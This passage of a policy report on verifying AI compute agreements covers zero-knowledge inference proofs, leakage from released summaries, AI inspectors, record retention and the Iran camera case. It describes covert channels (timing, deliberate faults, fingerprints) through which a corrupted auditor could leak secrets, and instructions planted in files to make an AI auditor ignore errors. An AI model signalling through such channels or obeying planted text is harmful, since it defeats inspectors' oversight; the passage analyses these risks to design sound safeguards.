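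However, each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the calculation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model's weights, and he therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, from Anthropic, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used per token, and proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100. At that speed, two H100s could prove Cankaya's daily sample of 3,200 requests within a day. By the same calculation, zkLLM would have needed 87 A100s in 2024, for a model that uses slightly fewer parameters per token. This comparison somewhat overstates FlashProve's advantage, because its developers measured that speed on passages of 1,024 tokens and the work per token grows with length. By default,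 FlashProve also proves only one token of each passage, and it does not check random word choice.

Even so, the main obstacle to proving a small random sample now seems to be that these systems prove a slightly different model from the one customers normally use, rather than the amount of computing required. Proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so researchers first convert the model. Solberg's converted version gives the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, although for the newer models he tried, it scores within two percentage points of the original on two standard tests. FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two collections of text.

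An operator can avoid the mismatch by serving the converted model to its customers. Otherwise, Song points out, an honest operator may be unable to prove an answer that its real model gave. Song proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the original calculation and allowing for rounding in each. With the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the computing and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples, and even with the default settings, a proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds in one mode. Cankaya suggests imitating the chip's exact rounding inside a proof, which would remove the mismatch, but he describes this as an open problem.

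Other recent results show how much the headline numbers depend on what a system proves:

- *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on just 16 tokens. That test used ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds because it opens only a random path through the model. The proof has to include the weights along that path, so an operator would give away a little of its model each time.
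- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives 41 to 59 seconds for a certificate about the outcome of training. The certificate covers a single pass through the finished model, so it cannot by itself show how much computing the training used.

Most systems also make the model's architecture public, including its number of layers, even when they hide the weights. Some companies treat the architecture as a trade secret. Researchers have hidden both the architecture and the weights for image-recognition networks, but not yet for large language models.

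A zero-knowledge proof could eventually make the auditing room unnecessary, and the inspectorate's programmable cluster would no longer need to handle readable weights. Cankaya treats this as his plan B, for when the technology is ready. The inspectorate would still need the taps and the guards, because a proof about declared work cannot rule out undeclared work.

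## What a released summary says and what it leaks

A *summary release* gives the inspectorate an agreed result from a check inside the facility, such as a verdict or a total, instead of the raw observations. In Cankaya's design, the computers in the auditing environment must all produce the same result before it leaves the building, but the parties still have to decide what that result may contain. A long report could reveal the secrets that the sealed room protects, but a single word may not show whether the operator complied.

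### Forms of summary

An answer chosen from *k* possibilities carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. This limit gives a rough way to rank summaries by how much they could disclose.

| Form | Example | Question it can answer | Question it cannot answer | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Pass" | Did the checked records obey the agreed rule? | How close did the operator come to breaking it? | 1 bit |
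| Category | "Training", "inference" or "other" | What kind of work did this pod do? | Which model ran, and for what purpose? | 1.6 bits |
| Total | 8 × 10²⁴ operations | Did the site stay below a cap? | Did one run use them, or a million small jobs? | 83 bits for an exact number up to 10²⁵ |
| Histogram | The number of training jobs in each of ten size bands | Was any single job too large? | Were several jobs parts of one run? | About 200 bits, with counts up to a million |
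| Written finding | A page of text | Why did a check fail? | Anything the writer left out | About 24,000 bits |

A verdict works well when the parties can state the rule precisely in advance, for instance that every sampled answer must come from an approved model. But an inspectorate that sees only the verdict gets no warning if a site moves closer to a limit each month.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could establish a workload's category by showing that its chips' activity matches an approved signature, such as that of a particular public model answering questions on a cluster of 128 chips. They expect such signatures to look much the same whether customers ask about sports or cybersecurity, which protects the customers but also means that a category cannot reveal a banned use. The software that assigns categories also needs updating whenever a new type of workload appears,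 which requires someone to see the code.

An exact total of up to 10²⁵ operations can carry 83 bits of information. If the parties round it to the nearest 10²⁴, only 11 values are possible and the capacity falls to about 3.5 bits. A histogram of job sizes also shows whether any one job was large, although an operator could still split a forbidden run into ten smaller jobs. It exposes a customer when a band contains only one job and only one customer is big enough to have run it. Statistical offices often blank out such small counts. They have to blank out at least two, because a reader could recover a single missing count by subtracting the others from the total.

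A written finding is the only form of summary that can explain anything, but it is also the hardest to control. Someone who can choose between "large" and "big" can hide one bit of information in the choice, and three independent clusters would almost never produce the same paragraph. Written findings therefore make more sense after people have investigated a failure than as a routine output, and the parties will need a procedure for resolving disputes over the wording.

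### How small answers add up

If the inspectorate receives *K* answers, each with *k* possible values, the information *I* that it gains has an upper limit:

$$I \le K \log_2 k$$

A thousand answers with four possible values each can carry up to 2,000 bits, but they usually carry far less. If 99% of verdicts are "pass" and the failures occur at random, a thousand verdicts carry about 81 bits, because each "pass" is easy to predict. The 2,000-bit limit matters when someone chooses the questions or corrupts the answers to extract a secret.

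*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses this formula to limit what an inspector can learn about private files by asking an AI model about them. The model must choose each reply from four permitted options, so a reply reveals at most two bits, and a typical budget of 40 questions limits the leak to 80 bits per session. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to extract model weights or a 256-bit encryption key.

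The argument is convincing for weights, because the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples would take about 270 million years to leak at 80 bits a day. A key, however, is safe only if there are few sessions. An inspector who asked whether the first bit of the key was a 1, then the second, and so on, would have all 256 bits after seven sessions. The budget should therefore cover the whole period in which a secret is worth stealing.

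Counting bits also ignores how much each one matters. A single bit is enough to reveal a sudden rise in a defense ministry's usage.

#### Subtracting one total from another

Two totals that are harmless separately can together reveal how much computing one customer used. Suppose the invented facility reports that all customers used 855,000 chip-days in March and that commercial customers used 810,000. A reader can subtract to find that the government customer used 45,000, or five pods running all month, even though the operator never released a figure for that customer. If the difference in April is 135,000, the reader can also tell that the government customer's use has tripled.

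Leaving out the second total doesn't always help, because customers know their own use. At a site with only two customers, each could subtract its own use from the published total to find the other's.

Overlapping questions have the same effect. Suppose an inspector may ask only how many pods in a pair belong to the government customer. The answer is one for pods A and B, one for B and C, and two for A and C. The inspector can then deduce that A and C belong to the government customer and B does not, without asking about any pod individually.

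In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that slightly inaccurate answers can still reveal private data. They considered a database with one secret bit for each of *n* people and an attacker who can ask for the sum of the bits over any group. If the errors are much smaller than √*n*, the attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database in a practical amount of computing time by asking about roughly *n*(log *n*)² random groups. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, so errors of one or two would offer little protection.

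An inspectorate that can ask new questions every week poses a greater risk to the operator than one with a fixed list, even if each question looks harmless. Letting the inspectorate change a limit creates the same risk. If the cap is fixed, the answer to "Is the total below 10²⁵?" reveals one bit. If the inspectorate can change the number each time, it can use ten answers to narrow the total to within a thousandth of the range.

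### Adding noise

*Differential privacy*, which Nissim introduced with Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one party from a published result. The publisher adds random noise, large enough that the result would look much the same without that party's data. Formally, let *D* and *D′* be two sets of records that differ only in one party's data, and let *M* be the noisy calculation. For every set *S* of possible results,

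$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one party's data can change the probability of any result by at most about 10% when ε = 0.1, and by a factor of up to 2.7 when ε = 1.

For a total, the publisher can draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale *b*, which is also the average size of the error, should equal the most that one party could contribute, divided by ε. If no customer can use more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations and ε is 1, then *b* is 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

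This works badly near a legal limit. The probability that the noise pushes a total up by more than *t* is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-t/b}$$

If a site used 8 × 10²⁴ operations under a limit of 10²⁵, noise of more than 2 × 10²⁴ would make it look like a violator. With the noise scale above, that happens about 18% of the time. A site that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ would look compliant just as often. To keep its risk of a false accusation at 1%, an honest operator would have to stay below about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the limit.

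Repeating the measurement with fresh noise would reduce the error, because random errors average out, but it would also weaken the protection. The values of ε add up over releases, so twelve monthly totals at ε = 1 carry only the guarantee of a single release at ε = 12, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 160,000.

Noise is much better suited to publishing statistics about many sites than to enforcement. If a country's data centers together performed 10²⁷ operations, the same noise would change the published figure by about 0.2% on average and still hide any one customer's share. The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to its published 2020 census counts for similar reasons. In enforcement, the inspectorate is asking about one operator, so noise that hid that operator's contribution would hide the answer. The auditing environment should therefore calculate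 the exact total and release only whether it exceeds the fixed limit.

If the parties do want noise, neither should choose it alone, because an operator could pick a convenient value and an inspectorate that knew the value could subtract it. They could instead draw the noise jointly inside the auditing environment by exchanging committed random numbers, as Cankaya and colleagues do to clean network traffic. The clusters would then all add the same noise and could still agree on the result.

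### Refusals, delays and deliberate faults

A missing answer can also reveal information. If the operator answers questions about 95 pods and declines to answer about five, the inspectorate can guess which pods the government rents. Refusing only the questions whose answers would expose someone leaks information in the same way. It is safer to decide which questions are off limits before anyone knows which pods will be sampled, and to refuse those questions for every pod. Rowstron's 80-bit limit rightly counts "unsure" and "error" as answers.

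The time an answer takes can also leak information. When Rowstron tested simple questions on his own software, the answers took between 16 and 126 seconds. If a corrupted auditor could choose among 16 distinguishable delays, each reply would carry six bits instead of two, and 40 questions could leak up to 240 bits. Rowstron suggests making every reply take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. A monthly release at a fixed hour would reduce the timing leak further, as long as it goes out at that hour whatever the result.

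Deliberate faults are harder to prevent, because they exploit the rule that the clusters must agree before a result leaves. A malicious cluster that has found a secret could block the release with a wrong answer when the next bit of the secret is a 1, and give a correct answer when it is a 0. The inspectorate could then read the secret from which results are missing. Cankaya, who takes this attack from earlier work by Yen and Joye, proposes capping the rate of faults, but he leaves open what leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable, if any.

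A cap on faults reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, because the position of each fault also carries information. With 300 separate results and no cap, a malicious cluster could send up to 300 bits. If the parties allow up to three faults, it could still send about 22 bits, because there are about 4.5 million possible patterns of faults. It is better to release one result for the whole batch, stating only whether the number of faults was within the cap. The inspectorate then can't see which checks failed, and the cluster can use the faults to send only one bit.

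### AI inspectors

A program with fixed rules can check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a set of conversations is part of a fraud takes judgment. A human inspector who read the conversations would remember them. Several designs therefore use an AI model that reads the conversations and can release only a short answer.

In an arrangement called an "auditor in a box", both parties agree on a model, its instructions and the permitted output, then run the model on private data inside a secure enclave. A simple filter on the output can enforce a one-bit limit even if the model misbehaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a version in which a language model inspects a company's private software for known flaws and releases only a score. A score from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7 bits.

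An openly available model makes it easier for both sides to trust the box, but an operator can then practice on its own copy until it finds a text that fools the model. The parties could prepare several models and pick one at random just before the audit, so that the operator would need a text that fools all of them.

#### Agentic Witnessing

The most detailed test comes from Rowstron at ARIA, a British government research agency. In his system, the owner of the files first records digital fingerprints of them, so that any later change can be detected. An AI auditor can then list, search and read the files, up to a set number of requests per question, such as 50. The inspector's own AI system breaks a broad question into many small ones and never receives the auditor's reasons. The auditor and the owner both sign a chain of fingerprints covering everything they exchanged.

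Rowstron tried this on the software behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as secret. For each paper, the system had to decide, among other things, whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the results came from that code. It answered "yes" to 37 of these 42 questions, and Rowstron judged that the other five answers seemed correct too. According to a second AI tool with full access, one of the programs consisted of empty files. When Rowstron gave the system the wrong paper for each program, it answered "no" to all 42 questions.

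Each audit took 20 to 91 minutes and up to 54 small questions. Seven of the 21 audits with the correct paper needed more than 40 questions, so the typical budget would not have covered them in one session. In an earlier trial on Rowstron's software, the auditor noticed that the code lacked the question budget that his draft paper described.

The results were less stable on matters of judgment. Three other questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. None depended on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed when Rowstron swapped it. He reports less than 20%, which seems to include the 42 questions about the paper. The second AI tool disagreed with 11 of the 63 original answers. Its agreement with the rest is not fully independent evidence, because it also ran on Google's Gemini.

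The test also left out the hardest parts of the security problem. Rowstron's processor lacked the necessary enclave, so he simulated one. The auditor used a remote Gemini model, so Google's servers received whatever the auditor read. Rowstron expects enclaves on AI chips to remove this compromise eventually.

An owner can also plant instructions in its files, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that he cannot reliably prevent this and relies on the signed record, which would contain the planted text and could later serve as evidence. But only the owner can decrypt the detailed record. A domestic regulator could ask a court to make the owner do so, while a rival state would need the owner's consent. The fingerprints also cover only the files that the owner supplied, so a "true" result does not apply to a folder left out of the audit.

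#### Reading a chip's activity

Other inspectors judge a workload from its physical traces, without reading any text. Cankaya describes one that Hausenloy and Li built around the AI model Claude. It reads recordings of power, utilization, memory, clock speeds and temperature, then returns a verdict with a confidence level and the signals it relied on. In a demonstration, it classified work as training or inference and estimated the size of the model being run. Cankaya reports no accuracy figures. The confidence level and cited signals would help someone check the verdict, but a corrupted inspector could hide a much longer message in them than in a one-word verdict.

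*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a different classifier that does a similar job. Its data set covers 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy when operators did not try to deceive it. That is impressive for readings that contain no weights or prompts, but too low for automatic accusations. If the classifier misread honest inference 1.8% of the time, a daily check of the invented facility's 100 pods would raise nearly two false alarms each time.

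False alarms cause the operator trouble and reduce its confidentiality. Scher and Thiergart expect that a verdict would not normally expose sensitive data, but that the operator might have to reveal more after a flag. With two false flags a day, such extra disclosures would soon become routine.

A determined operator can also produce misleading traces. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three methods of recognizing training from a power signal. Every method classified five non-training workloads, including inference with regularly timed requests, as training in at least 97% of traces. When real training ran on loosely coordinated chips, two of the methods detected it only 59% and 47% of the time. More detailed power measurements would not solve the problem, because a decoy could perform the calculations of training and discard the result. The permitted wording of a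 verdict based on power alone should therefore be no stronger than "this pod's power use follows a training pattern", because the claim "this pod trained a model" needs other evidence.

Anthropic's Clio, which analyzes how customers use Claude, uses AI summaries more modestly. According to Cankaya, only high-level summaries reach its human developers, and Anthropic deliberately does not connect them to automatic enforcement. That seems a sensible model for questions of judgment, given the instability in Rowstron's results. An AI inspector could choose which records to check more strictly, with a repeatable test used to determine whether the operator passed.

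### When a summary is too coarse to check

The European Union's reporting scheme for data centers shows how a summary can protect its data suppliers so well that outsiders cannot use it. The scheme covers energy and water rather than AI, but it is one of the few existing systems that collect figures from individual data centers on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to send information and performance figures to a European database, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) explains.

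Article 5 requires the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced this clause to nearly identical proposals from Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope. The first draft had said only that the data would appear in aggregated form. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* adds that the clause blocks disclosure even in response to formal requests for documents. The Commission rejected the accusation of copying, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

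The public therefore sees only national figures, and these are incomplete. Schmidt and Joyner report that 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, had submitted data, which means nearly 1,400 were missing. They also report that the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. If a country's reported water use fell by a fifth, a reader could not tell whether its data centers had used less water or several large ones had stopped reporting.

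Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that operators might stop reporting if the Commission published site figures. That is a real concern for any scheme that depends on cooperation, but a weak defense of this one, since most operators already don't report. Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete it. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that the Commission was signaling it would keep the clause largely intact.

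A rating for each site could be a partial compromise. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, sorts data centers into lettered classes by power usage effectiveness, the energy a whole site uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A ratio up to 1.15 earns an A, and one up to 1.25 earns a B. The letter lets customers compare sites without learning how much each one computes. But a neighboring town could not use it to learn how much electricity a site draws, because a small data center and a huge one can both earn an A.

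The Commission and national authorities hold the individual figures and can question them. In the designs for AI monitoring, the inspectorate would see only a summary, much as the public does, so it needs a way to tell a clean result from an incomplete one. The summary should include how many checks took place and how many records were missing. The inspectorate should also receive fingerprints of the underlying figures beforehand. An auditing environment could then recalculate a disputed total from the original records.

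### A release form for the invented facility

The inspectorate challenges 300 random pod-hours each month to check the hypothetical facility's declaration that it runs only inference. Both sides receive the following form at noon on the fifth day of the next month.

| Field | Permitted entries | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Site, month and version of the form | Fixed in advance | 0 bits |
| Result of the checks | "No training found", "training found" or "unresolved" | 1.6 bits |
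| Checks completed | "All 300" or "fewer" | 1 bit |
| Challenged records missing or altered | "None" or "some" | 1 bit |
| Chip time matched to declared work | "At least 90%" or "less" | 1 bit |
| Ledger of storage drives | "Balances" or "does not balance" | 1 bit |
| Emergency maintenance sessions | "0 to 2", "3 to 5" or "more" | 1.6 bits |
| Disagreements between clusters | "Within the cap" or "above the cap" | 1 bit |
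| Fingerprint of the full report, which stays on site | Calculated from the report | None, if nobody can influence it |

The form has 288 possible combinations of entries, so it can carry about 8 bits a month, or 98 a year. One page of free text could carry more than 200 times as much as a year of forms.

The first result reads "no training found" because 300 clean checks do not prove that no training took place. The form always covers the whole site because, if the inspectorate could also request a form for only 99 pods, it could compare the two and learn about the remaining pod. None of the fields mentions a customer.

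The last field is a 256-bit fingerprint, which has more bits than all the other fields carry in two years. Whoever chose the random number that protects it from guessing could try many numbers until the fingerprint encoded part of a message. The two sides should therefore draw that number jointly, and all three clusters should calculate the fingerprint from the same report.

If the checks find training, the inspectorate needs to know where to look. Cankaya suggests that the release could then identify the fingerprints of the suspicious data. Naming one of the month's 72,000 pod-hours discloses about 16 bits and reveals which pod was involved and when. That is twice as much information as the whole routine form discloses, so the parties should allow it only after a failed check.

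## How long raw records are kept

The *retention window* is how long an operator must keep raw observations. If a release form reads "training found", the inspectorate will want to examine records from the suspicious hour and the weeks around it, which it can do only if the operator still has them. A long window also lets inspectors check old records against later suspicions and with newer software. Cankaya thinks this would deter cheating, because a cheater would have to guess which tricks future software will miss.

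Keeping records longer increases the amount of data that a thief could steal, a court could demand or a government could use for another purpose. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users with no part in the suit had asked it to delete. The order lasted until September. An archive built for compute monitoring would probably attract similar demands.

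### Four retention periods

The conflict is easier to manage if the parties set a separate retention period for each of four kinds of material, which differ greatly in size and in how much they reveal.

| Material | Who holds it | Suitable period | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | The operator, on site | Weeks or months | Very large and full of secrets |
| Commitments | Both sides | The life of the agreement | Small, with no readable content |
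| Released summaries | Both sides | Permanent, in practice | Nobody can verify that a rival deleted its copy |
| Records under a preservation hold | The operator, on site | Until the question is settled, with a date for review | Someone may need them as evidence |

A *preservation hold* is an order that suspends the deletion of specified records while a question about them is open.

Even commitments reveal a little, because if a network tap computes one hash per megabyte, the number of hashes per hour shows how busy a pod was. The tap could instead combine the hashes into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one remained. The inspectorate would receive 32 bytes a day for the whole site. The operator would have to keep the full set of hashes, and could later prove that a record belonged to that day by supplying about 33 other hashes, or one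 kilobyte.

### The size of the archive

Each pod in the invented facility has 5 gigabits per second of monitored traffic, which amounts to

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{9}}{8} \times 86{,}400 \approx 5.4 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes a day}$$

Raw records take up 54 terabytes a day per pod, or 5.4 petabytes a day for all 100 pods. Keeping them for 90 days therefore requires about 486 petabytes, or 32,400 drives of 15 terabytes each. The facility's servers contain 60,000 drives.

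Storing these records is expensive but possible. If storage costs $20 per terabyte and an AI chip costs $30,000 (both round assumptions), the drives would cost about $10 million, or roughly 1% of the price of the chips. A backup copy would raise that to about 2%, more than the 1% that Cankaya ideally wants the whole monitoring system to cost.

The commitments take up much less storage than the raw records. At one 32-byte hash per megabyte, the site produces about 173 gigabytes of hashes a day, and a year's worth fits on five drives. Hashing larger blocks would reduce the storage further, but each challenge would then bring more unrelated data into the auditing environment. Cankaya leaves the block size for the parties to negotiate.

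#### Regenerating records instead of storing them

An operator can answer a challenge with a regenerated record instead of a stored one if every byte matches. Cankaya therefore allows the operator to either store the traffic or ensure that it can be reproduced. If a pod loads the same one-terabyte model every time it restarts, the operator can store the file once and record each time it crossed the link. The operator can also discard a model's answers and regenerate them by exact replay if the inspectorate asks.

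If the operator could regenerate everything except prompts and answers, 90 days of records would take about 5.5 petabytes to store instead of 486. Cankaya's example of a commercial fleet, scaled down to 30,000 chips, handles about 2.6 billion requests a day. At 6,000 tokens per request and four bytes per token, the prompts and answers come to about 61 terabytes a day, or 1% of the traffic. These figures are rough because Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic at AI data centers as an open question. His cost estimate for network taps assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the customers' requests and answers.

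Exact regeneration is harder for packets than for text. Ordinary operating systems divide the same data into packets differently from one run to the next, which would change the fingerprints. Cankaya reports that custom networking software can produce identical packets every time, but the tests he cites were unpublished when he wrote. The operator would also need the random values that the gateway wrote into the packet headers, and every version of the weights and software it used during the window. If it replaced its chips in week six, it would need a way to reproduce the old chips' rounding for weeks one to five. The operator cannot regenerate remote logins or files from outside, so it has to store them.

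Regenerating answers instead of storing them reduces storage more than it improves privacy. The operator must still keep the prompts, about 230 billion over 90 days, and a thief who stole them along with the model's weights and settings could recreate the answers.

### Choosing a window

The value of a longer window depends on how late suspicions arise, and nobody has data on this for AI. As an illustration, suppose the delay between a violation and the first suspicion follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. A suspicion that has not yet arisen is then equally likely to arise on any given day. With a window of *W* days, the share of cases in which the record still exists is

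$$1 - e^{-W/60}$$

| Window | Storage, one copy | Cases still checkable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 16 petabytes | 5% |
| 30 days | 162 petabytes | 39% |
| 90 days | 486 petabytes | 78% |
| 180 days | 972 petabytes | 95% |
| 365 days | 1,971 petabytes | 99.8% |

Extending the window from 30 to 90 days makes another 38% of cases checkable and requires another 324 petabytes of storage. Extending it from 180 days to a year makes less than another 5% checkable and requires about 1,000 more petabytes. On these assumptions, a window of 90 to 180 days looks reasonable, but a different mean delay would change that range.

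The table also treats a violation as a single moment. If a secret training run lasts 30 days and the delay begins when it ends, a 90-day window preserves some of the run's records in 78% of cases but all of them in only 63%. An inspectorate would need all of them to calculate how much computing the run used. With a 30-day window, it would have the complete record only if suspicion arose as soon as the run ended.

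More seriously, cheaters can influence the delay. An operator that knows its records disappear after 90 days could leave a secretly trained model unused until day 91. AI models become outdated quickly, so the window should be long enough that the model would lose most of its advantage during the wait. Random checks also help because they don't depend on suspicion. Checking 300 random pod-hours a month, as in the earlier example, would probably expose a month of training in one pod while all the records still existed.

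A site could also keep a random 1% of its pod-hours until they were two years old and delete the rest after 90 days. The two sides would draw the sample jointly, after the operator had committed to the records. This would add only about 35 petabytes of storage. A pod that trained for a month would leave 720 pod-hours of evidence, and the probability that none of them survived would be 0.99⁷²⁰, or less than 0.1%. The sample would be nearly useless for detecting a violation that took a single hour, because the record of that hour would have a 99% chance of deletion.

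#### What the US government asked of its own agencies

A 90-day archive of complete traffic would go far beyond what the US government has required on its own civilian networks. An August 2021 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set four levels of logging, and at the highest, Cankaya notes, agencies had to keep full packet captures (complete copies of network traffic) for 72 hours. The memorandum followed the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers were inside federal networks for months, yet many agencies lacked adequate logs to tell investigators what had happened, according to PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-21-31*.

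OMB rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026 and replaced it with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. OMB explained that keeping vast quantities of logs without clear utility had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, although the memorandum's maturity table requires six months of searchable logs only at the top level. The memorandum sets no separate period for packet captures.

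A log might record who opened a connection, when, and to which machine, but not everything that passed through it. That is often enough for an agency looking for an intruder. An AI inspectorate can't rely on logs alone, because the operator it suspects would write them. This justifies keeping some raw traffic, but the federal experience gives good reason to doubt that operators could keep it for very long without trouble.

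### After the record is gone

After the operator deletes a record, its commitment still proves that some record existed on a certain date. It can also authenticate a copy. If a whistleblower supplies what looks like the missing traffic, or it turns up in a forgotten backup, the inspectorate can hash it and check whether it matches the original exactly.

Nobody can recover a raw record from its hash commitment, because a one-megabyte record contains 8 million bits and the hash only 256. Inspectors also can't tell from the hash whether the work obeyed the rule, so an inspectorate with ten years of commitments and 90 days of records can check only 90 days of work.

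The parties therefore have to agree on how to treat a missing record. During the retention window, it should count as a failed challenge, as Cankaya proposes. After that, it should count neither for nor against the operator. Otherwise, an honest operator would have to keep every record forever to protect itself.

### Rules for safe deletion

An operator must not delete a record while a challenge to it is open, or the operator could avoid any difficult question by waiting for the record to expire. A challenge should be considered on time if the inspectorate sends it before the record expires, and the operator could keep expired records for another week in case a challenge arrives late. At the invented facility, storing the extra week of records would take 38 petabytes.

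Holds should begin automatically, because records would keep expiring while the inspectorate tried to persuade someone to order one. In the illustration, a ten-day delay would reduce the checkable share from 78% to 74% with a 90-day window, and from 39% to 28% with a 30-day window. The parties could agree on a list of triggers, such as a failed re-run, a missing fingerprint, a broken seal or a drive ledger that doesn't balance. The hold would stay in force while they followed the agreed procedure for contesting it.

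Holds also need limits. Thirty days of one pod's traffic take 1.6 petabytes, so an operator with 10% spare capacity in its archive could store 30 such sets. A hold on the whole site would fill that capacity in nine days. Holds should therefore name particular pods and dates, and lapse unless someone renews them for a stated reason. Otherwise an inspectorate could turn a 90-day window into a permanent archive by raising one suspicion after another. A hold also shows the operator where the inspectorate is looking, so the inspectorate may want to include some pods it doesn't suspect.

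The same rules apply to hardware. The failed drive from day 12 would stay in its locked cabinet for the full window, along with about 150 others if the site replaces 600 drives a year.

#### Witnessed deletion

The facility's traffic would fill 360 drives a day, far too many to shred. The operator could instead encrypt each day's records under a separate key, destroy that key when their retention period ends, and reuse the drives. A representative of each side would watch and record which key they saw destroyed, so that the operator could not delete a day's records early and claim it was a mistake.

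OMB includes a similar idea at the top level of its maturity table, where agencies retire logs through "two-gate approvals", a term the memorandum doesn't define. The memorandum sets deadlines only up to the level below, which requires encryption and regular hashing.

Witnesses to a deletion can't prove that nobody copied the key or the traffic beforehand. The operator handled the traffic in readable form from the start, so customers still have to trust it not to keep a private copy. Witnessed deletion mainly protects customers against someone who breaks into the official archive later.

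#### Limits on purpose

An agreement should allow people to use the archive only to check compliance with the agreement's rule. The auditing environment can enforce part of this by running only programs that both sides have approved, but the rest depends on law. A national statute could bar police and civil courts from using the records, but a foreign customer would have little means of checking that they obeyed it. Deleting the records on time protects that customer better than a promise not to use them.

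OMB's retention periods are minimums. Agencies may keep logs longer, and must give them to the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency on request after a suspected breach, as far as the law allows. These rules suit a government defending its own networks. For an archive of customers' conversations, the retention period should also be a maximum, with exceptions only for holds and any agreed long-term sample.

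### Iran's camera recordings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded activity in Iran for 16 months without being allowed to watch it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear program and extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran's parliament later passed a law ending the extra monitoring. On February 21, 2021, two days before that monitoring was due to stop, Iran and the agency agreed to continue "necessary" monitoring for up to three months. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the arrangement was meant to let the agency resume full verification if Iran returned to the deal.

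The cameras kept running, and the data stayed under seal in Iran. NDTV's *No Decision Taken On Erasing Nuclear Site Tapes* reports that Iran's atomic energy organization said it would delete the footage if the United States didn't lift its sanctions within three months. This made the retention period part of the negotiation over sanctions.

On May 24, the IAEA and Iran extended their technical understanding by a month, which the IAEA described as "up to 24 June". Iran's Supreme National Security Council (2021) said the extension would give the nuclear negotiations time to succeed, but it also said Iran would keep the data for one more month "as of 24 June", which could mean until late July. On June 25, the IAEA reported that Iran had not answered a letter asking whether recording and storage would continue. The speaker of Iran's parliament then declared that the agency would never receive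 the recordings, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires*.

Inspectors also had to replace the equipment's memory cards and batteries at least every three months, but the August 24 deadline passed without a visit (Institute for Science and International Security, 2021). Iran later allowed servicing again. In June 2021, an incident at a workshop for centrifuge parts in Karaj damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data. New cameras went in only in December, and the agency could not rule out that the workshop had produced parts in the meantime.

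The agency could not use even the intact recordings while they stayed sealed. Without them, it could not confirm whether Iran had begun making centrifuge components at another site, in Esfahan, according to Crisis Group.

In June 2022, Iran ordered the removal of the 27 cameras that served the nuclear deal, along with other monitoring equipment. The IAEA estimated in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that it might still be able to use the stored data if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. The cameras were not reinstalled in that time. That September, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said the agency would also have to determine whether the existing recordings were complete and accurate (The Jewish Press, 2022).

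By May 2025, the IAEA had concluded that it could no longer establish how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows, or how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, Iran had produced and still held. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) states that this knowledge cannot be restored. The agency lost track of Iran's enriched uranium separately, after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. No public report appears to show that Iran handed over the recordings or erased them.

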